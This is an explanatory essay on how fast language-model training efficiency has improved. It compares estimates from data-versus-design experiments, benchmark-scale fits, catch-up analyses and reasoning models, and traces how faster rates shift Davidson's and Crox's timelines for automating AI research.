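In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that compared better training data with better model design. They trained models using each year's public designs on each year's public training text. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while better design cut it 3.7-fold. With both together, the compute needed halved about every 18 months, which is faster than Cotra assumed but less than half as fast as the eight-month estimate.

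### Seven designs and seven datasets

For each year, the researchers chose one openly published recipe for building and training a language model, including its architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The first recipe was GPT-2's and the last was that of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models. They combined each recipe with each of seven public datasets. The oldest, OpenWebText, holds about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was made by filtering scrapes of the whole web much more carefully. Such filters can include a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model's performance.

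The training budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The largest budget was about fifty times that of the largest run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, but GPT-3's was about 31,000 times larger still. At each budget, the researchers varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and training text. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer.

The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on any one of the training sets would have favoured models trained on similar text. They then looked for the smallest compute budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched the older one's score. A 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP means that models trained on the newest data needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the score that models trained on the older data reached with 10^19 FLOP.

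| What changed | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45x to 1.57x | 20 months |
| Model design | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19x to 1.29x | 39 months |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x | 18 months |

The intervals cover one standard deviation, so they are narrower than the 90 and 95 per cent intervals in the 2024 study. The researchers think the real uncertainty about model design is larger still, because they could tune only a few training settings for each recipe.

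The separate gains multiply to 44x, but the joint gain is only about 15x. If the newest data gave its full 12x gain with the old design, also switching to the new design multiplied that gain by only about 1.25. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the Transformer.

This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They base it on tests of all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, in which the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But even if the effects on scores add, the equivalent savings in compute multiply only if every combination gains the same number of points from a tenfold increase in compute. The joint figure is the one to use in a forecast because it doesn't require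 this assumption.

The result for data also depends on the tests. The Pile, a dataset of 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of those sources have little to do with simple questions in English, and The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. A filter that selects pages for their effect on benchmark scores favors text that resembles the test, so some of the 12-fold gain comes from that resemblance and may not carry over to other tasks.

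### Why the rate is slower than threefold a year

At 3x a year, progress over six years would total 729x, about fifty times the joint gain in this experiment. The researchers give several reasons for the difference. Their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale or on long documents. They used one tokenizer throughout, which excluded any benefit from better ones, and counted only training operations, which excluded changes that reduce the computation needed to run a finished model. They chose recipes and datasets to represent each year and did not claim that these were the best available. They also measured benchmark scores, while the 2024 study measured perplexity.

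The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs. It also leaves out the gain from the Chinchilla law, because the researchers gave every recipe its best split between model size and data. Those two changes account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The remaining, smaller improvements in model design gave a yearly gain of 1.24x, a little below the 30 per cent a year that Steven Byrnes estimates for core methods in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

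A forecast that starts from 2020 methods already includes the Transformer but not the Chinchilla scaling law, which was published in 2022. The experiment therefore understates what a forecaster in 2020 should have expected from better methods, even before accounting for scale.

### What might change in larger models

Filtering helps small models because learning from useless text takes up some of their limited capacity. A large model has room to learn from mediocre text as well, but it needs far more text, and strict filtering leaves less. A developer who filters too strictly has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which the researchers say works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. The problem is greatest for leading models, which developers train on up to a hundred times as much text as the Chinchilla law recommends so that a smaller, cheaper model will perform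 well.

But small runs also don't expose the main weakness of the older data, its small size. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about six billion tokens. OpenWebText has enough for that without repetition. A run with GPT-3's compute would exhaust it, giving the newer datasets an advantage that this experiment couldn't measure. It isn't clear whether the gain from data would be larger or smaller than 12x at that scale.

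*DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project for comparing training sets, used its curated dataset to train a model with about seven billion parameters. The model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on 53 language tasks, with 6.6 times less training compute. Data curation evidently still matters at that size, but the 6.6x figure doesn't measure its effect alone. To get the most out of a small model, Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on some 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the point where extra training is an efficient use of compute. Stopping earlier would have saved compute even with the same data.

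The experiment is also a poor test of better model design because many of the important design changes since 2019 deal with problems that arise as training runs grow. Gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and chips can spend much of their time waiting for data. Moving the normalisation layers, for example, may save little compute in a small model but prevent a very large run from failing.

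A compute-equivalent gain can't easily capture the value of a change that makes a large training run possible, because without the change the run might not work at all. In a forecast, the benefit appears as growth in physical compute, since developers can use larger clusters. The slow rate for model design therefore suggests that forecasters shouldn't add a large separate efficiency gain for changes whose main effect was to make scaling possible, but it isn't evidence that a developer could have scaled up GPT-2's recipe unchanged.

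### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed much the same experiment in 2025, and expected better data to matter more than better model design. In his essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he argued that forecasters who divide progress into compute and algorithms attribute everything compute doesn't explain to algorithms. He would add data as a third term, and thinks it accounts for much of recent progress.

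His main example compares Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. In his view, Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic data, which is text generated by other AI models. Much of it was mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to the tasks developers use to test their models.

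The comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion, so a Qwen3 model the same size as a Llama 2 model would have used about 18 times as much compute. Millidge believes no realistic amount of training on Llama 2's kind of data would have closed the gap. That may be right for mathematics and programming, but he offers no measurement and describes his evidence as "just vibes".

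He also points to what developers spend on human experts. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. They pay doctors and scientists, among others, to write questions and worked answers. Developers also buy copies of websites and computer systems in which models can practise tasks by trial and error.

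In the 2026 experiment, better filtering of web text helped more than better model design at small scale and on easy questions, which supports a narrower claim than Millidge's. The experiment didn't test synthetic or expert-written data, which are central to his account of recent progress. Including them could make data's contribution much larger, particularly on the difficult tasks that developers pay experts to cover.

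Better training data is also a more natural explanation for rising benchmark scores than for the eight-month halving time. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted a fixed set of Wikipedia and news text. Replying to comments on his essay, Byrnes argued that better data helps only slightly on such a test, although extra Wikipedia text can clearly matter when the test comes from Wikipedia. Training on expert answers to medical questions would hardly affect the result.

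Whether a gain comes from data or from algorithms matters for how long the gains will last, though it makes no immediate difference to a forecast of when developers will have enough effective compute. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far by choosing from it more carefully. Synthetic data might extend the supply, but the experiment provides no evidence on how well that works. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that AI systems could do much of this work themselves by testing one selection after another, which might speed up progress on data.

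Millidge drew a different conclusion and moved his own timelines slightly later. He reasons that if developers need experts to cover each skill in detail, their models still lack the general ability to learn that a truly general AI would need. This objection applies to the compute requirement as much as to the rate of progress, because it implies that more effective compute of the present kind might not be enough.

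### Distillation and the compute that goes uncounted

Distillation, a form of synthetic data, causes a particular problem for measurements of efficiency. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger and better one, and the small model can then perform at a level that would have required much more compute if it had been trained on ordinary text.

Suppose a level of performance once took 10^24 FLOP of training. A developer now trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one, which reaches the same level with 10^23. Anyone who counts only the small model's training will report a tenfold gain in efficiency. But training both models took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, about ten times the original 10^24, and running the large model to produce the answers took more compute.

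Counting all of the large model's compute toward a smaller model would overstate what the smaller one required if the developer would have trained the large model anyway, or used it to train many smaller ones. A forecaster estimating how much compute a second company would need to match an existing model can reasonably leave out training that someone else has already done. But the first transformative model will have no better model to imitate, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a new level of ability much less directly than it speeds up catch-up progress.

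Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the price of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. One commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump in efficiency, after which small and large models improve at the same pace. Byrnes replied that a better large model produces a better small one at any given size, so the size needed for a fixed score keeps falling. By this reasoning, the price decline could continue, but it depends on developers continuing to train better large models.

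The same commenter argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is a good example. It had no larger model to copy, and its developer supplied the compute for all the games it learned from. The measurement of progress is wrong only when the compute total leaves out some of the compute used to generate the data.

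Ho and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this problem by excluding small models trained to imitate larger ones. Newer models are harder to screen this way because their developers may mix synthetic text into a much larger dataset without disclosing its amount or source.

### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat project, which Byrnes used to check his own estimate, also provides evidence from a model much larger than those in the experiment. According to Karpathy's calculation, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on hardware that cost $256 an hour, or about $43,000 in total. By January 2026, Karpathy could exceed GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with about three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of $73. Over those seven years, the cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months.

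That looks close to the 2024 estimate, but it is a fall in cost, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of it. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving breaks down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Fewer training operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | No |
| Better learning methods | 5x | Yes |
| Software optimisation | 2.5x | No |
| Better data | 8x | Yes |

Only the methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold gain, which means the number of operations halves about every 16 months. This is close to the 18 months in the 2026 experiment, and in both, data accounts for more of the gain than methods do. But the agreement is weak support because Byrnes fitted his factors to the total.

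Two other results from the project used the same kind of machine, so better chips don't explain the difference between them. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Better software, methods and data later cut the time to three hours. But the earlier project may have had a different performance target, so the eightfold improvement isn't a reliable rate.

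The records Karpathy publishes with *nanochat* show the effect of one change of data on its own. In March 2026, switching to a dataset from Nvidia cut the training time by 27 per cent, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, and brought the cost to about $48. The two previous record runs had each cut the time by only about 5 per cent, one by using less precise arithmetic and the other by processing more text at each step. The run before the switch had slightly overshot the target score, so some of the saving may come from stopping closer to it.

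A forecast that uses the 2.5-fold yearly fall in cost as the rate of algorithmic progress, and then adds a separate trend for hardware prices, counts the cheaper hardware twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar mistake in his estimate of about 4x a year. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that it can use only 40 per cent of their capacity, down from 60. If its engineers bring the share back to 60, they make training 1.5 times as efficient, but a forecast that assumes constant use of the chips already includes that gain in its growth of physical compute.

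## Estimates from models released since 2023

The 2024 study used data up to 2023 and scored models on how well they predicted ordinary text. Developers now compete on mathematics, programming and science questions, and much of the recent improvement comes from post-training, the stages that follow a model's general training. Several researchers have therefore estimated algorithmic progress from newer models' benchmark scores. Their headline estimates range from about 3.5x to nearly 60x a year, equivalent to halving times of just under seven months to about two months. The fastest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with a leading model, which is a different rate from the one Cotra needed for her forecast.

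### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly. Weak models all score near zero, and a year or two later the strong ones all score near the maximum. To get a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped function as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and α determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

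Zero on this scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so this trend isn't built into the scale.

A second equation separates compute from methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb / k).

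Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families (Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each), and the average k was 0.168. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding those they believed were distilled from larger ones. Together, these estimates imply algorithmic progress of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

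These numbers are at least consistent with each other. If training compute grows fivefold a year, larger runs add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability. Better methods add 0.30, and the total of 0.57 is close to the measured 0.55.

Other ways of analysing the same collection of models give very different rates:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
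| Same k, models with the best methods for their date | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Distilled models and one Qwen family included | 5x | 2x to 40x |
| k from all models, ignoring their dates | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k and yearly progress fitted together | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10x | 2x to 400x |

The 2.7x and 20x estimates come from almost the same calculation. Later models tend to be larger and to use better methods. A fit that ignores dates attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, so it overestimates k and underestimates the rate of progress. Adding the date removes that bias, but compute grew as methods improved, so the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

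Estimating k within families avoids the problem. It also avoids much of the selection bias that Whitfill found in the 2024 study, because the methods hardly vary within a family. But the result depends on twelve models from one company. The k of 0.20 for Llama 2 implies 4x a year, and the k of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to drop it.

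### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure of capability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure, called the time horizon, is how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

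Their calculation has the same structure as the one above. With every growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm per year:

algorithmic progress = (growth of time horizon / slope) − growth of training compute

The slope is how fast the time horizon rises with compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logs. Matching that growth with compute alone would require log compute to rise by 1.19 / 0.45 = 2.64 a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, subtracting ln 4 leaves 1.25 for algorithmic progress, or about 3.5x a year.

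That matches their published estimate, for which they took both growth rates from the models METR had tested. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2x to 37x. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by an uncertain slope. In the rounded example, a slope of 0.35 instead of 0.45 would raise the answer from 3.5x to about 7.5x. There is some sign of a lower slope, because the time horizon rises less steeply among the largest models in each family. If leading models also gain less from extra compute, 3.5x is too low.

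The estimates of 3.5x and 6x therefore hardly disagree. Each is well inside the other's interval, and both depend partly on Llama 3.1.

### A line through the least-compute models

Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoided estimating a slope for compute at all. He describes his method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each of a series of threshold scores, he then followed the same steps:

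1. List the models that reached the threshold, in order of release.
2. Keep the first one, and then each later model that used less compute than every model before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates.

The slope of the line is the number of orders of magnitude by which the compute needed falls each year. At a threshold of 40, for example, six models released between January and September 2025 give a slope of 1.22, or about 16x a year. These are the results for every threshold with at least two models on the line:

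| Threshold score | Models on the line | First model | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January 2025 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August 2025 | 2x |
| 55 | 2 | August 2025 | 11x |
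| 60 | 2 | August 2025 | 6x |

The median is 16x a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the slopes, favoring the thresholds he trusted more and excluding those of 50 or above. That came to 57x, the source of the 60x in his title.

The 30,000x estimate at a threshold of 45 shows how this method can go wrong. The first model to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth as much, although training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. The line for this threshold falls about 300-fold in less than seven months, and extending that rate to a full year gives 30,000x.

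Estimates based on fewer models are less plausible. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues note that it performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, a year. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, among them Grok 4, the rate at his threshold of 50 rose from 2x to about 3 × 10^16.

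Errors in the compute estimates also push the rate upward. The method selects whichever model appears to have used the least compute, so an underestimate can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless it is for the first model on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because of mistakes in the figures for a couple of models.

### What happens without the outliers

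Scher tested the effect of individual models by removing one at a time and refitting the line. At a threshold of 15, the rate stayed between 8x and 13x. At 40, it ranged from under 9x to about 17,000x, and at 10, where the line had only three models, from almost no progress to ten-million-fold.

One critic suspected that two models with a reputation for wasting compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, explained the whole result. Scher removed both and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable.

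Removing the threshold of 45 changes the average more than removing either model does, lowering it from 57x to about 25x with Scher's other weights unchanged. The median is therefore the better summary of his data, and the 60x in the title is misleading. Scher expected about 20x over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x. The critic's forecast for one threshold implied a fall of about 13-fold, so they disagreed mostly about how much to trust the method.

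As a further check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A smaller Qwen3 model, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher, which implies that the training compute needed fell by more than 40x a year. He chose the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their dates, so it can't represent the whole field. The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text to answer the index's questions, and the extra compute this required offset some of the reduction in training compute.

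### Easy targets and hard ones

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has suggested that measured progress is slower for low capability thresholds than for high ones. This could help explain the slow rate that Hernandez and Brown measured.

In Scher's data, the median rate is about 13x a year for thresholds from 5 to 20 and 26x for those from 25 to 45. It drops at thresholds of 50 and above, but each of those lines connects only two models, released weeks apart.

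The comparison has two problems. The lines for the lower thresholds start in 2023 and the others start in mid-2024 or later, so the higher rates could mean either that progress is faster on harder targets or that progress sped up over time. The lower lines also start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, far above a threshold of 5 or 10. Weaker models had reached some of those thresholds earlier, but they lacked either a compute estimate or a score on the index. Starting from a larger model than necessary exaggerates the later savings, so the true rates for easy targets may be lower, and the gap between easy and hard targets larger.

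Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison using narrow bands of capability, and their results don't support Alexander. The compute needed to reach a given capability fell 3x to 5x a year in the two lowest bands, 300x to 400x in the next two, between 10x and 40x in the middle of the range, and only 2x in the two highest. The bands overlap and share models, so the two largest estimates probably reflect the same chance result.

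Neither set of results shows a steady rise. Erdil and Besiroglu's results for images remain better evidence for Alexander's explanation than these data. The main 6x estimate isn't evidence either way, because its equation assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every level of capability. Ho and colleagues wanted to test that assumption but had too few leading models with widely different amounts of compute.

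### Why followers can improve faster than leaders

Scher measured catch-up progress. He distinguished it from frontier progress, which is how far improved methods extend what the most capable models can do. Developers who are catching up have the advantage of knowing that the target is possible, and they may know roughly how someone reached it. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, or wait for a rival to reach a new level inefficiently and then match it with less compute simply by avoiding the waste.

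Missing data add to that last effect. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out because outsiders have no good estimate of its training compute. His line for that level therefore starts with Grok 3 and falls more steeply than it would with o1 included.

Later developers have also had longer to prepare for the tests. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such preparation by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies report results with other benchmarks. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tuning for particular tests therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the trend, although a company can prepare for a kind of question without reporting a score on it.

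Catch-up isn't necessarily faster than progress at the frontier. The gain at the frontier may be larger than the later savings in compute, as Hernandez and Brown argued about AlexNet. Measuring the frontier gain would require scaling up the older method, which developers have little reason to do.

The catch-up rate determines how soon less well-funded groups can train a model as good as today's best, so it is the rate that matters for the spread of dangerous capabilities. A forecast of the first transformative AI needs the frontier rate instead. The estimates of 3.5x and 6x are closer to the frontier rate, but they assume that a few families of open models represent how every developer's models improve with compute.

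### The gain from reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement as this training.

Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate the pretraining compute needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, the model they assumed o1 was built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9x. With other reasoning models and two mathematics tests, and with a similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude models, the results ranged from 1x to 100x and centred on about 10x. Training the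 reasoning models probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used to train the models they started from.

The gain also makes each use of the model more expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without its extended reasoning, and turning that on multiplied the amount by another 10 to 20. A user could therefore pay for 20 to 60 times as much output. The special training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the tenfold gain, which would be roughly 3x each. Only the part from training is a saving in the sense Cotra's model uses, because the longer answers replace training compute with compute at the time of use.

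The gain also varied by task. Reasoning helped most in mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so provide a clear training signal. It hardly helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, and about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable data showed no improvement.

The tenfold figure is the size of a single step, so a forecast can't use it directly as a yearly rate. Spread over three years, a 10x step multiplies the yearly rate by about 2.2, which would raise a rate of 3x to 6.5x. Developers have kept improving this kind of training since, so the total may now be larger, but they publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to measure a trend.

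Capability scores suggest that progress became faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The gap overstates what reasoning added, because developers also moved their best efforts to reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain in capability had almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units, but they dated the change to April 2024, several months before o1. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, algorithmic progress would have been about 1.6x a year before the change and 12x after it. This calculation is rough, and their test falsely detected a change 38 per cent of the time in artificial data with a constant trend. The calculation still shows how a modest speed-up in capability can imply a very large one in algorithmic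 progress, because it holds the contribution of compute fixed and attributes the rest of the gain to algorithms.

### Amodei's 4x and Ho's 10x

People inside the leading companies have data that outsiders lack, but they rarely publish rates. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei guessed that progress was about 4x a year. He started from the 1.68x a year that Hernandez and Brown had measured, and said the rate had probably risen and that their figure left out hardware and engineering efficiency.

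His 4x therefore describes how fast the cost of reaching a given result falls, including the effect of better chips. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Dividing 4 by 1.49 leaves about 2.7x, close to the 2024 study's rate.

Byrnes's objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that some gains are counted twice therefore holds when a forecaster puts the 4x figure into a model that has a separate hardware trend. These gains include better use of existing chips and improvements such as a 1.3-fold cut in costs from adapting the training method to new chips that do lower-precision arithmetic faster.

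Byrnes also argues that 4x a year would mean a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which he finds unbelievable. This argument is less convincing, because 4x was Amodei's guess at the current rate, which he said had risen. Byrnes allows for this but thinks Amodei must still have in mind a gain of at least 3,000-fold, a figure that does not appear in Amodei's essay.

Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, the Rosetta Stone paper and the reasoning estimate, gave a best guess of 10x a year, including post-training, in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His 80 per cent interval was 2x to 50x. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from one day to the next.

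Ho also pointed out a problem with his estimate of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Better data may explain part of this gain, and Ho doubts that the rate was so high before post-training became important. A simpler comparison implies a slower rate of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

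A range of 3x to 10x a year seems reasonable for recent models. The lower half is more suitable for a forecast that counts only savings in training compute at the frontier. Even 2x a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, halves the compute required every twelve months, which is twice as fast as the fastest rate Cotra used.

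## Forecast models re-run with the faster rate

In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates for compute and algorithms into a forecasting model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's framework. The model's forecast for when AI could do all the work in the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. It moved to around 2030 only when Crox also cut the model's compute requirement by a factor of about five thousand. Scott Alexander has since argued that correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. Crox's results suggest a smaller effect, but nobody appears to have published a run of Cotra's spreadsheet with only that input changed.

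### Davidson's takeoff model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) places Davidson's model in a line of compute-based forecasts that goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Davidson focused less on the date than on how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to all of it. The summary published by Open Philanthropy, where he worked, describes the calculation as a distance (how much more capable AI has to become) divided by a speed (how fast it is improving).

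He kept the three parts of Cotra's forecast and her assumption that developers can get there by improving and scaling up existing methods.

He first replaced her steady rates of progress with a growth model from economics, in which progress depends on how many people and how much money go into research.

The second change let AI do some of the research before it could do all of it. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each cognitive task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. It counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if adapting the AI to the work would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year. Davidson's median requirement for AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks was 10^36 FLOP, and he assumed that AI able to perform 20 per cent of them would need 10,000 times less.

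In Davidson's simulation, each larger training run automates more tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain. Once AI can do 6 per cent of tasks, investors recognise its value and spending accelerates. He expected AI to have sped up AI research by a factor of at least 1.3, and perhaps 1.8, by the time it can do 20 per cent of tasks in the wider economy. In his simulations, AI's contribution to research shortened the time between 20 and 100 per cent by a factor of about 2.5. With his best-guess settings, AI reaches 20 per cent around 2036 and 100 per cent around 2040.

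The algorithmic input isn't a halving time. A user sets how fast research inputs grow and how much efficiency each doubling of those inputs produces:

yearly gain in efficiency = (yearly growth in research inputs)^returns

Davidson's model originally assumed that research inputs grew by about 19 per cent a year, including population growth, and that the returns were 1.25. That gives 1.19^1.25, or about 1.24x a year, a halving roughly every 38 months. Crox rounds the original rate to 30 per cent a year. By either figure, Davidson's starting rate was no faster than Cotra's average.

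Oddly, the default settings in Davidson's model didn't reflect the faster rates he knew about. In his account of the model, he cites halving times of 16 and 10 months for image recognition, and says his sense is that language models were improving faster still. He used these rates to argue that takeoff could be quick.

### Crox's two changes

Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2025 update, published on the forum LessWrong, to Crox. The first of his two changes was to replace the growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates, in which physical training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Effective compute then grows about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original. Crox calls this five times faster, which is the ratio of the two yearly factors. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, the new rate is 2.7 times the old one, and this ratio determines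 how much shorter the wait becomes.

Crox modeled threefold algorithmic progress a year by raising the growth of research inputs to 2.4x a year and leaving the returns at 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of inputs, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Keeping the old growth in inputs would have required returns above six. With returns that high, AI that helped with research even a little would have caused explosive progress in the simulation. Crox's choice is more cautious and fits Epoch AI's separate research on returns. It also means that threefold progress lasts only as long as research inputs keep growing at 2.4x a year.

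His second change was to lower the compute requirement, based on how much AI research he thought existing models could already do. He ran the model with each change separately and then with both:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The faster growth rates bring the forecast date forward by more than five years when the requirement is 10^36 FLOP, but by only three or four years when it is lower, because less growth is needed to reach it.

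None of these runs isolates the effect of algorithmic progress. The first change also raised the share of the world's computing power used for training and sped up hardware research. Both of these can only bring the date forward, so correcting the algorithmic input alone should not have moved Davidson's date earlier than late 2034.

Algorithms may still account for much of that movement. The model caps training at 10 per cent of the available computing power, and with the original settings training reaches that cap around 2029. Faster growth in the training share only brings that date forward, and Crox doesn't list the cap among his changes. By the early 2030s, training would therefore take about the same share of computing power in both versions, and most of the remaining difference would come from better algorithms and hardware.

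### Why the compute requirement fell

Crox estimated that AI models from late 2024 could automate between 1 and 10 per cent of AI research tasks, and used 2.5 per cent as his central figure. His best evidence was a METR test of research engineering, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored about as well as human researchers did in roughly four hours. He admitted that the percentage is hard to support with data.

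He estimated the effective compute of these models at about 10^27 FLOP, partly by guessing the size of some of them from the prices their developers charged. Davidson estimated that AI that can do all tasks needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1 per cent of them. The gap from 2.5 per cent is a little over five orders of magnitude, so the requirement for doing all tasks falls from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

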